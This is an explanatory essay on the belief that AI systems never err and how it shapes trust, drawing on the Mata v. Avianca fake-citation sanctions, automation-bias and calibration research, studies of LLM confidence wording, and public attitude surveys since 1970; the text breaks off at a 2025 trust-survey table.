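# The belief that AI systems are infallible, and its effect on trust in high-stakes decisions

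## What it means to believe an AI system infallible

To believe an AI system infallible is to believe that it never errs, or errs so rarely that nobody needs to check its output. People can believe this about a tool they use, such as a chatbot or a program that reads X-rays, or about a system that helps decide their own case. The belief matters most in fields like medicine and law, where an unquestioned error can lead to a missed diagnosis or a lost lawsuit. Engineers and psychologists were studying pilots' and plant operators' misplaced trust in automatic controls before today's AI existed.

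The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in federal court in New York. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about thirty years of practice, had to answer the airline's motion to dismiss his client's injury claim. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported his argument. He had never used it before and took it to be "like a super search engine". Six of the decisions it produced did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it in March 2023, and that June Judge Castel sanctioned both lawyers and their firm. According to the sanctions order, Schwartz told the court that he had worked under the "false perception" that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". When the airline's lawyers wrote that they could not find the cases, he assumed ChatGPT had got them from somewhere harder to reach.

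Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that until an order of 4 May he "still could not fathom" that ChatGPT could invent cases. By then Schwartz had read the airline's brief, had understood from two earlier orders that the judge could not find the cases either, and had searched for one of them, *Varghese*, without success. His account of when and why he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real also changed between sworn statements. Castel found that he had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance", which means avoiding confirmation of what one has reason to suspect. Schwartz also had a motive to claim a naive belief, because he faced sanctions. His testimony is good evidence of how people express a belief that AI is infallible, but weaker evidence that he held that belief for as long as he claimed.

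Many more such filings have followed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the database's total at about 712, with about 90% from 2025. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The database includes only filings that somebody caught, and it doesn't show whether the lawyers thought AI couldn't invent material or knew the risk but were in a hurry. After three years of publicity, the second group may well be larger.

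### Four meanings of "infallible"

People use the word for four different things, and someone can hold any one of them without the others.

One form of this belief is that the system never makes mistakes. Schwartz, a lawyer who used ChatGPT to find cases, believed something narrower. He accepted that it might return a case that a higher court had since reviewed, but did not think it could return one that did not exist. By his own account, he still saw a point in checking and confirmed two of the cases in his firm's database. The court did not share his belief, and Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes lawyers responsible for what they file.

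The belief that an AI system is infallible is distinctive because it survives failed checks. Suppose a lawyer thinks that one in a hundred of a system's citations might be fake, and that a search never finds a fake case and fails to find one real case in twenty. After one failed search, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a fake at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, and a careful lawyer looks further. A lawyer who believes the system infallible starts with a probability of zero, which no number of failed searches can raise, and has to explain the missing case some other way, for instance by assuming it is unpublished.

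A person can also think that a system makes mistakes, but too rarely to be worth checking. LoDuca trusted his colleague Schwartz in a similar way, which did not require thinking him incapable of mistakes. He read the brief for "flow" and grammatical errors but looked at none of the authorities, because he believed that the work of a colleague of more than twenty-five years would be reliable. Most people trust pocket calculators in the same way, usually with good reason.

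The error-free demand is the view that a machine must make no mistakes if people are to use it, whether or not it actually makes any. Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, interviewed 16 women at a Swedish hospital where an AI tool was reading mammograms alongside radiologists in a trial. Most of the women expected technology in healthcare to make no mistakes; "it should be a hundred percent", one said. They were more forgiving of radiologists, because they saw mistakes as human. Yet many were sceptical of what AI can do at present, some expected it to struggle with dense breast tissue or implants, and a few said that neither humans nor machines can be right every time. With only 16 volunteers the proportions mean little, but the interviews show that a demand for error-free machines and doubts about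 current AI can exist in the same group.

An institution can act as if a system could not err even when hardly anyone in it believes that. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing et al., 2023) describes a Copenhagen radiology department that used an algorithm to grade knee X-rays for osteoarthritis and to sort patients without immediate supervision by a clinician. An earlier validation had found the algorithm wrong in 13% of cases, roughly as often as human readers. It misclassified the first patient. In an informal poll, 44 staff members said they would accept errors in 6.8% of cases on average from AI and 11.3% from humans, so the department was using a tool that erred about twice as often as its staff said they would accept. A specialist later read every image, so the algorithm's result stood only until then. A rule or practice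 that treats a system's output as right until someone proves it wrong is a presumption of correctness, and English courts have applied one to computers.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The Copenhagen department relied on its algorithm more than its staff trusted it. Researchers distinguish reliance from trust to describe such gaps. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does with the output, such as following, checking or overriding it. In their model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and the intention becomes action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.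 A belief that the machine is infallible comes at the start of this sequence, and workload or self-confidence can later cancel its effect on reliance or produce the same effect without it.

Some philosophers object that nobody can really trust a machine, because trust assumes good will in whoever is trusted. Everett, Claessens and colleagues reply in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not they should. For a belief about error, the part of trust that matters is the expectation of reliability.

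People's stated trust in AI also does not always match their behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it, and a cross-cultural study whose participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their minds by similar amounts on the advice of either. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of some 1,500 people at a breast clinic, 66.1% preferred to have a radiologist report their mammogram even if AI were more accurate, so a better error rate alone would not make these patients rely on AI. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behaviour with causes other than trust, including saving time and reducing workload.

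Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss problems it failed to flag. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. She had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. She warned those students that the aid could be wrong but told them that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

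Hardly any of these students thought the aid infallible. On average they estimated its reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%. Only three of 40 called it 100% reliable, and even those three gave failure rates above zero when Skitka asked for figures. The students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, which seems to reflect delegation more than a belief that the aid was infallible. They were undergraduates earning course credit, with no real aircraft at risk, so the size of the effect may not be the same in a cockpit. But the experiment does show that a person can obey a wrong instruction without believing the machine infallible. Having the aid also raised the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, so the students had some reason to rely on it.

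### Calibration as two numbers

A person can trust a system too much or too little on a given class of cases, such as citations in a legal brief. Let *p* be the share of those cases in which the person expects the system to be right, and *a* the share in which it is right. Trust is calibrated when *p* equals *a*. Overtrust is when *p* is higher than *a*, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is when *p* is lower. For someone who fully believes the system infallible, *p* is 1.

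Skitka's students had a *p* of about 0.81 and an *a* of 0.94, so by this measure they undertrusted the aid, even though they made errors by following it. Lawyers can easily overtrust their tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools, which retrieve real documents before they write an answer. A lawyer who expected a tool of that generation to be right every time would have overtrusted it by 0.17 to 0.33. One who expected it to be right nine times in ten would still have overtrusted it by 0.07 to 0.23, without believing it infallible. Someone can also believe a system infallible and barely overtrust it. If the system is right in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, *p* = 1 is too high by only 0.0001.

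Trust can match a system's overall accuracy and still be too high in particular cases. Lee and See call trust specific when it follows differences between a system's functions, or changes in its performance over time or between situations. Suppose a mammography tool is right for 97% of women with ordinary breast tissue and 77% of women with dense tissue, and that one woman in ten has dense tissue. Its overall accuracy is 95%. A radiologist who expects 95% accuracy on every image has calibrated trust on average, but overtrusts the tool by 18 points for women with dense tissue, whose images are the hardest to read.

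The actual accuracy can also be hard to measure. Lenskjold and colleagues note that experts disagree about knee osteoarthritis on X-rays, so what counts as an error is open to dispute. According to *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of mammography screening, algorithms that do well on research datasets may err more often in real clinics or in new populations, and a technical update can alter the images in ways that people don't notice but that change the output. A user whose trust was calibrated last year may therefore overtrust the same product today.

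### Why the stakes matter

Calibration alone is not enough to decide when to check an output, because the decision also depends on how much harm an error would do. If *e* is the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss that a check would prevent and *c* the time or money that checking takes, then checking is worthwhile when *e* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose that a system fails once in a thousand cases and that a check takes five minutes. If the system recommends films and a bad film wastes two hours, skipping the check wastes about seven seconds per recommendation on average, so errors are too rare to be worth checking for. If the system reads mammograms and each failure shortens a woman's life by a year, skipping the check loses an average of nearly nine hours of life per image, so checking is well worthwhile even though the error rate is the same.

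A single error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are false alarms or missed cases. The women whom Viberg Johansson and colleagues interviewed would rather have more false alarms than one missed cancer, so for them two equally accurate tools could differ greatly in value. Two of the women said a machine's mistakes could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. Lenskjold and colleagues explain that most approved medical algorithms do not learn after release, so they grade the same image the same way on day one and on day 100. The demand for error-free AI is therefore partly rational, since a fault repeated across a whole screening programme is worse than the same number of scattered errors. But this does not justify requiring zero errors. Radiologists are scarce and their time has other uses, so the Copenhagen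 team asked whether a slightly less accurate machine might still be worth having.

### From belief to correction

*Mata* shows how a belief about a machine can lead to harm to other people. A user may already hold such a belief, for example as a perfect automation schema, a mental template in which machines work perfectly or not at all, or as a machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that machines do things better. The belief then encourages reliance. In this case, Schwartz quoted from excerpts and never had the full text of any decision that ChatGPT generated. The chatbot's error ended up in a court file, and the airline's lawyers and Judge Castel spent time searching for cases that did not exist. He wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but he sanctioned the lawyers because the rules make them the gatekeepers of their own filings.

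The correction came from outside and only at the end. The airline's lawyers first suggested the problem on 15 March, and Schwartz admitted it on 25 May. In Copenhagen, the correction came quickly and changed the team's belief in the algorithm. They had spent almost a year planning its introduction, but after it misread a single knee, they were surprised at how sceptical of it they had become.

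## How the belief forms

The Copenhagen staff had formed expectations of the algorithm before it first misread a knee, and the error contradicted them. People form such expectations from their general idea of what machines are like, the wording of a system's answers, a run of good results, or what companies, employers and journalists say about the system. Most experiments on these influences measure people's trust in a system or their estimate of its accuracy, and either can be high without the person believing that the system never errs.

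### Ideas about what machines are like

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues introduced the perfect automation schema in *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task* (2002). In three experiments, nearly 275 students searched pictures with advice from an automated aid or a human one. In questionnaires the students favoured the automated aid, but during the task they were more likely to disregard it. Dzindolet argued that people expect mistakes from other people but not from machines, so an error they would forgive in a person discredits a machine. On this account, people who believe machines are perfect rely on them too little once they see an error.

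*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) turned the idea into a two-part questionnaire. One part measures high expectations, or how well a person expects automation to perform. The other measures all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation works either perfectly or not at all. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a later paper on a related scale, scores on the two parts correlated only weakly, and only all-or-none thinking predicted how far a person's trust fell after an error. So some people expect a lot from machines but don't decide that a machine is useless after one mistake.

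Gibson, Capiola and colleagues report that the questionnaire has poor internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to questions about the same thing often don't agree. This noise makes correlations look weaker than they are, so the two parts may be more closely related than the 2015 results suggest. Gibson's team wrote an updated version that produced more consistent answers, but it predicted people's trust and their intention to rely on a system about as well as the old one.

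The machine heuristic is a weaker belief than infallibility, because a machine can do better than people and still make mistakes. Yang and Sundar, in *Machine heuristic* (2024), developed a scale for it from three surveys. They first asked 270 people open questions. They then gave 448 others a set of statements, looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and confirmed the grouping with another 411. This produced seven statements that measure how strongly someone holds the heuristic, and six sets of words for machines, which they labelled expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous. The last two labels are negative, and none of the six means free of error.

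Not everyone uses a mental shortcut that favours machines. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) studied automated moderation of online content. They distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced judgements. Users who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines. Their trust in an AI system may come more from a low opinion of people than from knowledge of the system.

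More recent evidence raises doubts about what the machine heuristic does. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short post containing a true or false claim, from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the heuristic more strongly rated the claim as more accurate and its source as more credible. But across the whole sample, ratings did not differ between the human and AI profiles. A difference appeared only among people who scored high on the heuristic, and only in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. Scales that measure the heuristic may therefore partly measure a readiness to believe sources of any kind.

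Direct tests have given less support to the perfect automation schema. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three preregistered online experiments with 281, 268 and 274 participants. Each participant made ten decisions, seeing a recommendation before each one. In the first experiment, they assessed loan applications. In the second, they estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was bright enough to be possibly malignant. In the third, they made a similar estimate for coloured pixels that represented reactive material at a chemical plant.

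The researchers told participants that the recommendations came from an AI based on neural networks, from an established decision support system with a fixed algorithm, or from an experienced colleague. They described every source as more than 90% reliable and said such support was now widely used. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong. In the loan task, for example, the source recommended granting a full loan to someone with no job and large debts. At the end, participants rated their trust in the source from 0 to 100. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would like such a source to be the only judge of their own case.

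| Task | Trust in colleague | Trust in AI | Trust in decision support system | Judged by colleague | Judged by AI | Judged by decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 2.79 | 3.68 | 3.93 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.10 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 2.35 | 3.30 | 3.03 |

Participants trusted the colleague most in all three tasks, and they forgave a machine's error at least as readily as the colleague's. Rieger and colleagues call this an "imperfect automation schema". When participants imagined that the decision was about them, the preference reversed, perhaps because they hoped a machine would be less biased. Even so, the average ratings for being judged were all below 4, the middle of the scale, so on the whole participants were reluctant to let any single source decide about them.

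The researchers could not tell overtrust from inattention, so they excluded the 77 people who had followed the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, about one in six of those who received one. This probably removed anyone who received the wrong recommendation and believed its source infallible. The exclusion could hide a difference in how people react to errors by machines and by humans. It doesn't explain the higher trust in the colleague, which the researchers found again when they repeated the X-ray task with only correct recommendations.

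Earlier experiments may have found that people expect more of machines than of humans because the human adviser was not an expert. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested this in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), using a simulated X-ray task in which the support supposedly came from an AI, an expert or a novice. Every participant received perfect support, then support with errors, then perfect support again. They trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell after the errors and then recovered, and participants forgave all three sources to a similar degree. A glossary entry by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, *Imperfect Automation Schema*, accordingly defines the schema as a pattern of lower trust in AI than in human experts, before and after a failure. Whether people expect more of a machine seems to depend on which human they compare it with. A patient who compares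 an AI tool with a consultant radiologist may expect less of it than a student who compares a chatbot with a classmate.

People can also prefer a machine without thinking it more accurate. *Putting a human in the loop* describes an experiment in which participants could delegate a decision to an algorithm or to another person. The experimenters had made the two equally accurate and told participants so, yet 66% chose the algorithm. Participants also followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely than the almost identical human ones. A researcher who saw only these choices could easily mistake them for evidence that participants believed algorithms do not err.

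### Fluent and confident wording

A chatbot usually explains its answers in writing, unlike the automated aids in older experiments. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how such explanations affect people's estimates of accuracy. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared participants' estimates with probabilities derived from each model's internal calculations, which users don't normally see.

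They first measured calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their error was about 26 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 29 for PaLM 2 and 17 for GPT-4o, compared with about 10, 15 and 14 points, respectively, for the models' internal probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants' error came mainly from overestimates.

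Participants were also poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, their ratings favoured the correct one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The internal probabilities favoured the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better calibrated than the others.

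Some of this apparent overtrust probably comes from the choice of questions. To cover all levels of model confidence, Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who knew its usual accuracy and gave 85% for every answer would have seemed overconfident by 22 points. This hardly affects the result for PaLM 2, which was right on 51% of all the exam questions and 50% of the selected ones. These models are now several generations old. Current ones would get far more of these questions right, so the same high confidence in their answers would be less mistaken.

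In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the models' explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. However, the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

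Participants judged answers that began with "I am not sure" clearly less likely to be correct than those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and judged both less likely to be correct than those that began with "I am sure". This is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that the models were infallible, since someone who believed that would have no reason to lower an estimate when a model expressed doubt. It suggests that much of the overtrust came from missing information. UC Irvine (2025) noted in its announcement of the study that language models did not automatically indicate how confident they were.

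Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability. They recalculated the participants' errors using only the ratings in which the two already agreed. Calibration error fell from 26 to 15 points for GPT-3.5, from 29 to about 23 for PaLM 2 and from about 17 to 11 for GPT-4o. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was about 20 points, still below the original 26.

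Better calibration did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those same questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to correct an answer even if they doubted it. A lawyer with a legal database is in a better position, because the lawyer can look up a doubtful citation.

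Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models write more confidently than their internal probabilities warrant, but they tested neither. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. The other is that a model that has already produced an answer may generate text that fits it, much as people find extra reasons for a choice after making it.

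### A run of good results

A user may also conclude from experience that a system never errs. Suppose a user assigns a probability of 0.9 to the system never erring and 0.1 to it being right 95% of the time, and the next 50 outputs all seem right. A system that never errs would certainly produce this run, while one that is right 95% of the time would do so with a probability of 0.95^50, or about 0.08. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system never errs rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.08), or about 0.99.

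If the user notices an error in the next output, the probability they assign to the system being infallible drops to zero, because an infallible system could not have made it. Their estimate of the system's accuracy falls much less, from about 99.96% to 95%. A single error can therefore end the belief that a system is infallible and still leave good reason to use it.

The calculation assumes that the user would have noticed any error. Suppose instead that the user notices only one error in ten, because checking takes time. A system that is right 95% of the time would then have a probability of about 0.78 of seeming faultless over 50 outputs. Seeing no errors in that run should raise the user's probability that the system never errs only from 0.90 to 0.92. Someone who never checks learns nothing from the run and should stay at 0.90. But such users may count every unchecked output as a success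 and arrive at 0.99 anyway.

A check that finds a problem may not settle the matter, because the check itself can be wrong. If the user's check catches every error but also raises a false alarm on 2% of correct outputs, one alarm after the 50 good outputs lowers the probability that the system is infallible only from 0.99 to 0.97. Four alarms in a row are needed to bring it below one half. A person who has seen a long record of success can therefore reasonably blame the check first, up to a point. But someone who starts at exactly 1, like the lawyer who thinks a fake citation is impossible, will have to blame the check no matter how many alarms it raises.

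How far confidence falls after an error also depends on what else the user thought possible. Someone who thinks in all-or-none terms might consider only a perfect system and one that is right half the time. After 50 correct outputs and one error, this person's estimate of accuracy falls from almost 100% to 50%, although the system has been right in 50 cases out of 51. Someone who had also allowed for 99% accuracy would lose far less confidence. The belief in perfection and the harsh reaction to failure can thus both come from failing to consider anything in between.

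Fifty outputs is also a short record. A system that errs once in a hundred cases has about a 60% chance of handling 50 without an error, so many of its users will have seen nothing go wrong. Users may also assume that a system that does well at one kind of task will do well at another. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on this by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan. People assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar also writes good sentences, and the researchers argue that they form beliefs about language models in the same way. A lawyer who has seen a chatbot summarise 50 contracts correctly may therefore trust it to find case law.

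In the experiments by Rieger and colleagues, participants were much less certain after a short clean record than these calculations might suggest. In the loan task, those who had received ten correct recommendations put the source's reliability at 86% on average. Those who had received one obvious error among the ten put it at 83%, when the true figure was 90%. Someone who began by thinking every level of accuracy equally likely would estimate 11/12, or about 92%, after ten successes. Participants received no feedback on their own ten decisions, so they may have doubted some recommendations that were correct. Across both groups, average estimates were even lower in the X-ray task (77%) and the chemical plant task (75%).

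*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation because they expected it to be perfect and so give its errors too much weight. That could explain why Skitka's students estimated their aid's reliability at 81% when it was 94%, but not why participants in the loan task who received only correct recommendations, and so saw no obvious errors, also gave too low a figure. However, ten decisions in an online experiment are a poor guide to what someone believes after using the same tool at work every day for a year.

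### Mystique, marketing and endorsement

Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before he asked it for cases, so his belief cannot have come from finding it reliable in the past. Much of what a first-time user believes about a system comes from how other people talk about it. *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), by Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford, describes one influential way of talking about deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in which a network learns patterns from large amounts of data. Researchers and commentators credit deep learning systems with superhuman accuracy and also say that nobody can fully explain how they reach their results. Campolo and Crawford call this combination enchanted determinism, which presents the system as both a precise calculator and something close to magic.

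One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is an attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If a system's makers report high accuracy in such a task but can't explain it, outsiders may take the lack of an explanation as a sign that the machine detects something people can't. Critics also have no particular step to challenge. Campolo and Crawford support their argument by analyzing what researchers and commentators have written, which doesn't establish how many people come to believe that AI is infallible for this reason. A lack of explanation can also put people off. Some consumers who were turned down by an algorithm, for example, were less dissatisfied when they were told its purpose.

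*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of AI's mystique. The researchers compared 27 countries in one study and individuals in six others. They measured what people knew about AI, mostly with tests of factual knowledge, and how willing they were to use it. People who knew less were generally more willing, including students who were considering AI for their assignments. In four surveys, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

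The researchers' explanation is that people who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical and to feel awe when it does things that seem to need human qualities, such as judging how funny a joke is. In their last study, they varied whether the tasks seemed to need such qualities. For tasks that did not, the relationship reversed, and people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

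These studies are evidence against the idea that ignorance makes people think AI infallible. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI generally rated it as less capable but were keener to use it. Awe may therefore lead people to rely on a system without raising their estimate of how often it is right. A small group who know little about AI could still think it never errs without this showing in the average.

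*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) also narrows the finding about use. It reanalyzes the third study, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. The original analysis averaged the five answers. Inouzhe Valdes reproduced the overall result, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds (image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps).

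The link was strong for the other four kinds. The predicted chance that a person had not used a given tool rose from 50% at the lowest level of AI knowledge to 82% at the highest. For writing assistants it rose only from 27% to 35%, and the link between knowledge and frequency of use was too weak to distinguish from chance after adjusting for age, income and other factors. That link became statistically significant with the original study's control variables, so Inouzhe Valdes does not treat it as zero. The firmest conclusion is that people who knew less about AI were more likely to have tried its less familiar products. Trying a product is quite different from accepting a chatbot's answer without checking it, as a lawyer or doctor might.

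Companies may gain from keeping AI mysterious. Tully and colleagues advise businesses to design products for people who know little about AI and to emphasise how magical it seems, and they warn that demystifying it may make it less appealing. A firm can follow this advice without claiming that its product never errs, but if customers use the product partly out of awe, the firm has less reason to tell them where it fails.

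People can also come to believe that a system is accurate because an institution uses it. Rieger and colleagues told all their participants that such support was widely used, and the participants still estimated its reliability at well below the true figures. Because every participant was told this, the experiments cannot show how much lower the estimates would have been otherwise. A patient can reasonably take a hospital's use of a tool as evidence in its favour if the hospital would have rejected an inaccurate one, but the strength of that evidence depends on the standard the hospital applied. The Copenhagen department adopted its algorithm after a validation had found it wrong in 13% of cases, so a patient who inferred from its use there that it was almost never wrong would have been mistaken.

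## What surveys of the public have found since 1970

In February 1947 Alan Turing, the mathematician who first described the modern computer in principle, gave a lecture in London about a machine he was designing. In it he discussed an objection to machine intelligence. For some systems of logic, no machine can correctly sort every formula into those the system can prove and those it can't, so a machine that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give none, while a mathematician would keep looking for new methods of proof. Turing replied that mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, and that a machine should be allowed to make occasional mistakes too. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (reprinted in Jack Copeland's *The Essential Turing*, 2004).

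Turing also predicted that people would excuse the mathematician's blunders and show the machine "no mercy". More than 75 years later, women at a Swedish hospital similarly demanded that an AI tool make no errors, and forgave radiologists more readily. Turing was arguing about what people should require of machines, and he had no data on what people believed about them. Researchers surveyed the public later, but few of their surveys included questions about mistakes.

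### Computers in the early 1970s

Robert Lee published a study of North American attitudes toward computers in 1970. According to *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, a later article about Australians, the people in Lee's study saw computers as either "beneficial tools of mankind" or "awesome thinking machines". Someone can hold either view and still expect computers to make mistakes. The Australians worried more about losing their jobs and the control computers could have over their lives.

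In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine surveyed the American public. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a short item in the journal *Computer* that is probably about this survey, reports that a majority of Americans believed computers improved life.

A Canadian survey from the same year asked more directly about error. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (Social Survey Research Centre, 1972), commissioned by the federal government, reports interviews with 1,030 people in June 1971. Of these, 45% agreed that computers are "extremely accurate and exact", 45% disagreed and 10% had no opinion. In the same survey, 29% said they had experienced a computer error, typically in something like a printed bill. Even if all of them disagreed with the statement, another 16% of the sample disagreed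 without reporting an error.

Of the same respondents, 69% agreed that computers can cause serious errors because they leave out human factors. At least 14% must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a person can trust a machine's arithmetic and still expect a bad result when the calculation omits something important.

Before the survey, the researchers held group discussions and interviews in Toronto and Montreal. Some French speakers called the computer "la savante" (the learned one) or "machine idéale", and the researchers compared their attitude to awe before a supreme being. Participants also thought that information from a computer was unbiased. The researchers thought this was because the machine seemed so impersonal that people forgot the programmer, whom they never saw. These remarks sound more like a belief that computers are infallible than any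 of the survey answers do, but they come from a few dozen people at most.

David Ahl, the founder of the magazine *Creative Computing*, asked most directly about computer error. His *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* reports responses from 843 people in the United States and Germany between February and July 1975. They rated 17 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In the results that *Creative Computing* (1976) printed, 67% of adults and 72% of young people agreed that programmers and operators make mistakes but computers are, "for the most part, error free". About 10% of each group agreed that computers make mistakes at least 10% of the time, while 77% of adults and 60% of young people disagreed.

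Ahl treated both statements as a test of knowledge. He scored the first as true and the second as "absolutely false", so a person who thought computers were mostly error free counted as well informed. He was unhappy that about a third of the answers were wrong or undecided.

The sample was not typical of the public, because about a third of respondents had education or experience in computing. Ahl also gives conflicting figures for the share of young people, which is 36% in his text but 543 of 843 in his table. This barely affects the result for the "error free" statement, since overall agreement is 69% or 70% either way.

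Neither statement measures whether people believe computers are infallible. "For the most part" allows for some mistakes, and someone who thought computers were wrong 5% of the time would also have rejected the 10% figure. The first statement also makes two claims, so some people may have agreed with it mainly because they thought programmers make mistakes.

### Machine errors and programmers' errors

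Ahl's answer was reasonable for the computers of 1975. A programmer wrote out every step, and the machine followed them. If a customer received an absurd electricity bill, a clerk had probably mistyped the meter reading or a programmer had used the wrong tariff. The computer had multiplied the numbers correctly, and someone could find the human mistake and fix it.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had already distinguished "errors of functioning", in which an electrical or mechanical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which its output is false. A machine can work as designed and still produce a false output. His example was a machine that generalizes from particular cases, which people must expect to be wrong sometimes. Ahl's "error free" statement was true of functioning, but the customer with the absurd bill cared whether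 the output was correct.

Most current AI systems work in the way Turing described. Developers choose the examples and the training procedure, and the system derives its own rule from them. If 100 knee X-rays look the same in every respect the system can measure, but 10 of the knees are diseased, the most accurate rule classifies all 100 as healthy. It is wrong about those 10 even though the processor worked perfectly and no programmer made a mistake.

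Someone who thinks only people make mistakes will look for a human error behind a doubtful result. If the result came from a learned system, there may be no human error to find, and they may then conclude that the result is right. Some of a system's errors come from human choices, such as training it on too few images of older patients, but correcting every such choice would still leave the errors involving the ten diseased knees.

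This may be one way people come to a false belief about AI from a true belief about computers. How many people do so is unknown, because the main recent polls did not include a statement like Ahl's.

### Willingness to trust AI in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), measured trust in AI among more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, asked "How willing are you to trust AI", either in general or in a particular use. They counted anyone who was at least "somewhat willing" as willing.

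| Type of AI | Willing to trust (%) | Neither (%) | Unwilling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 52 | 18 | 30 |
| AI in general | 45 | 19 | 36 |
| Generative AI | 44 | 19 | 37 |
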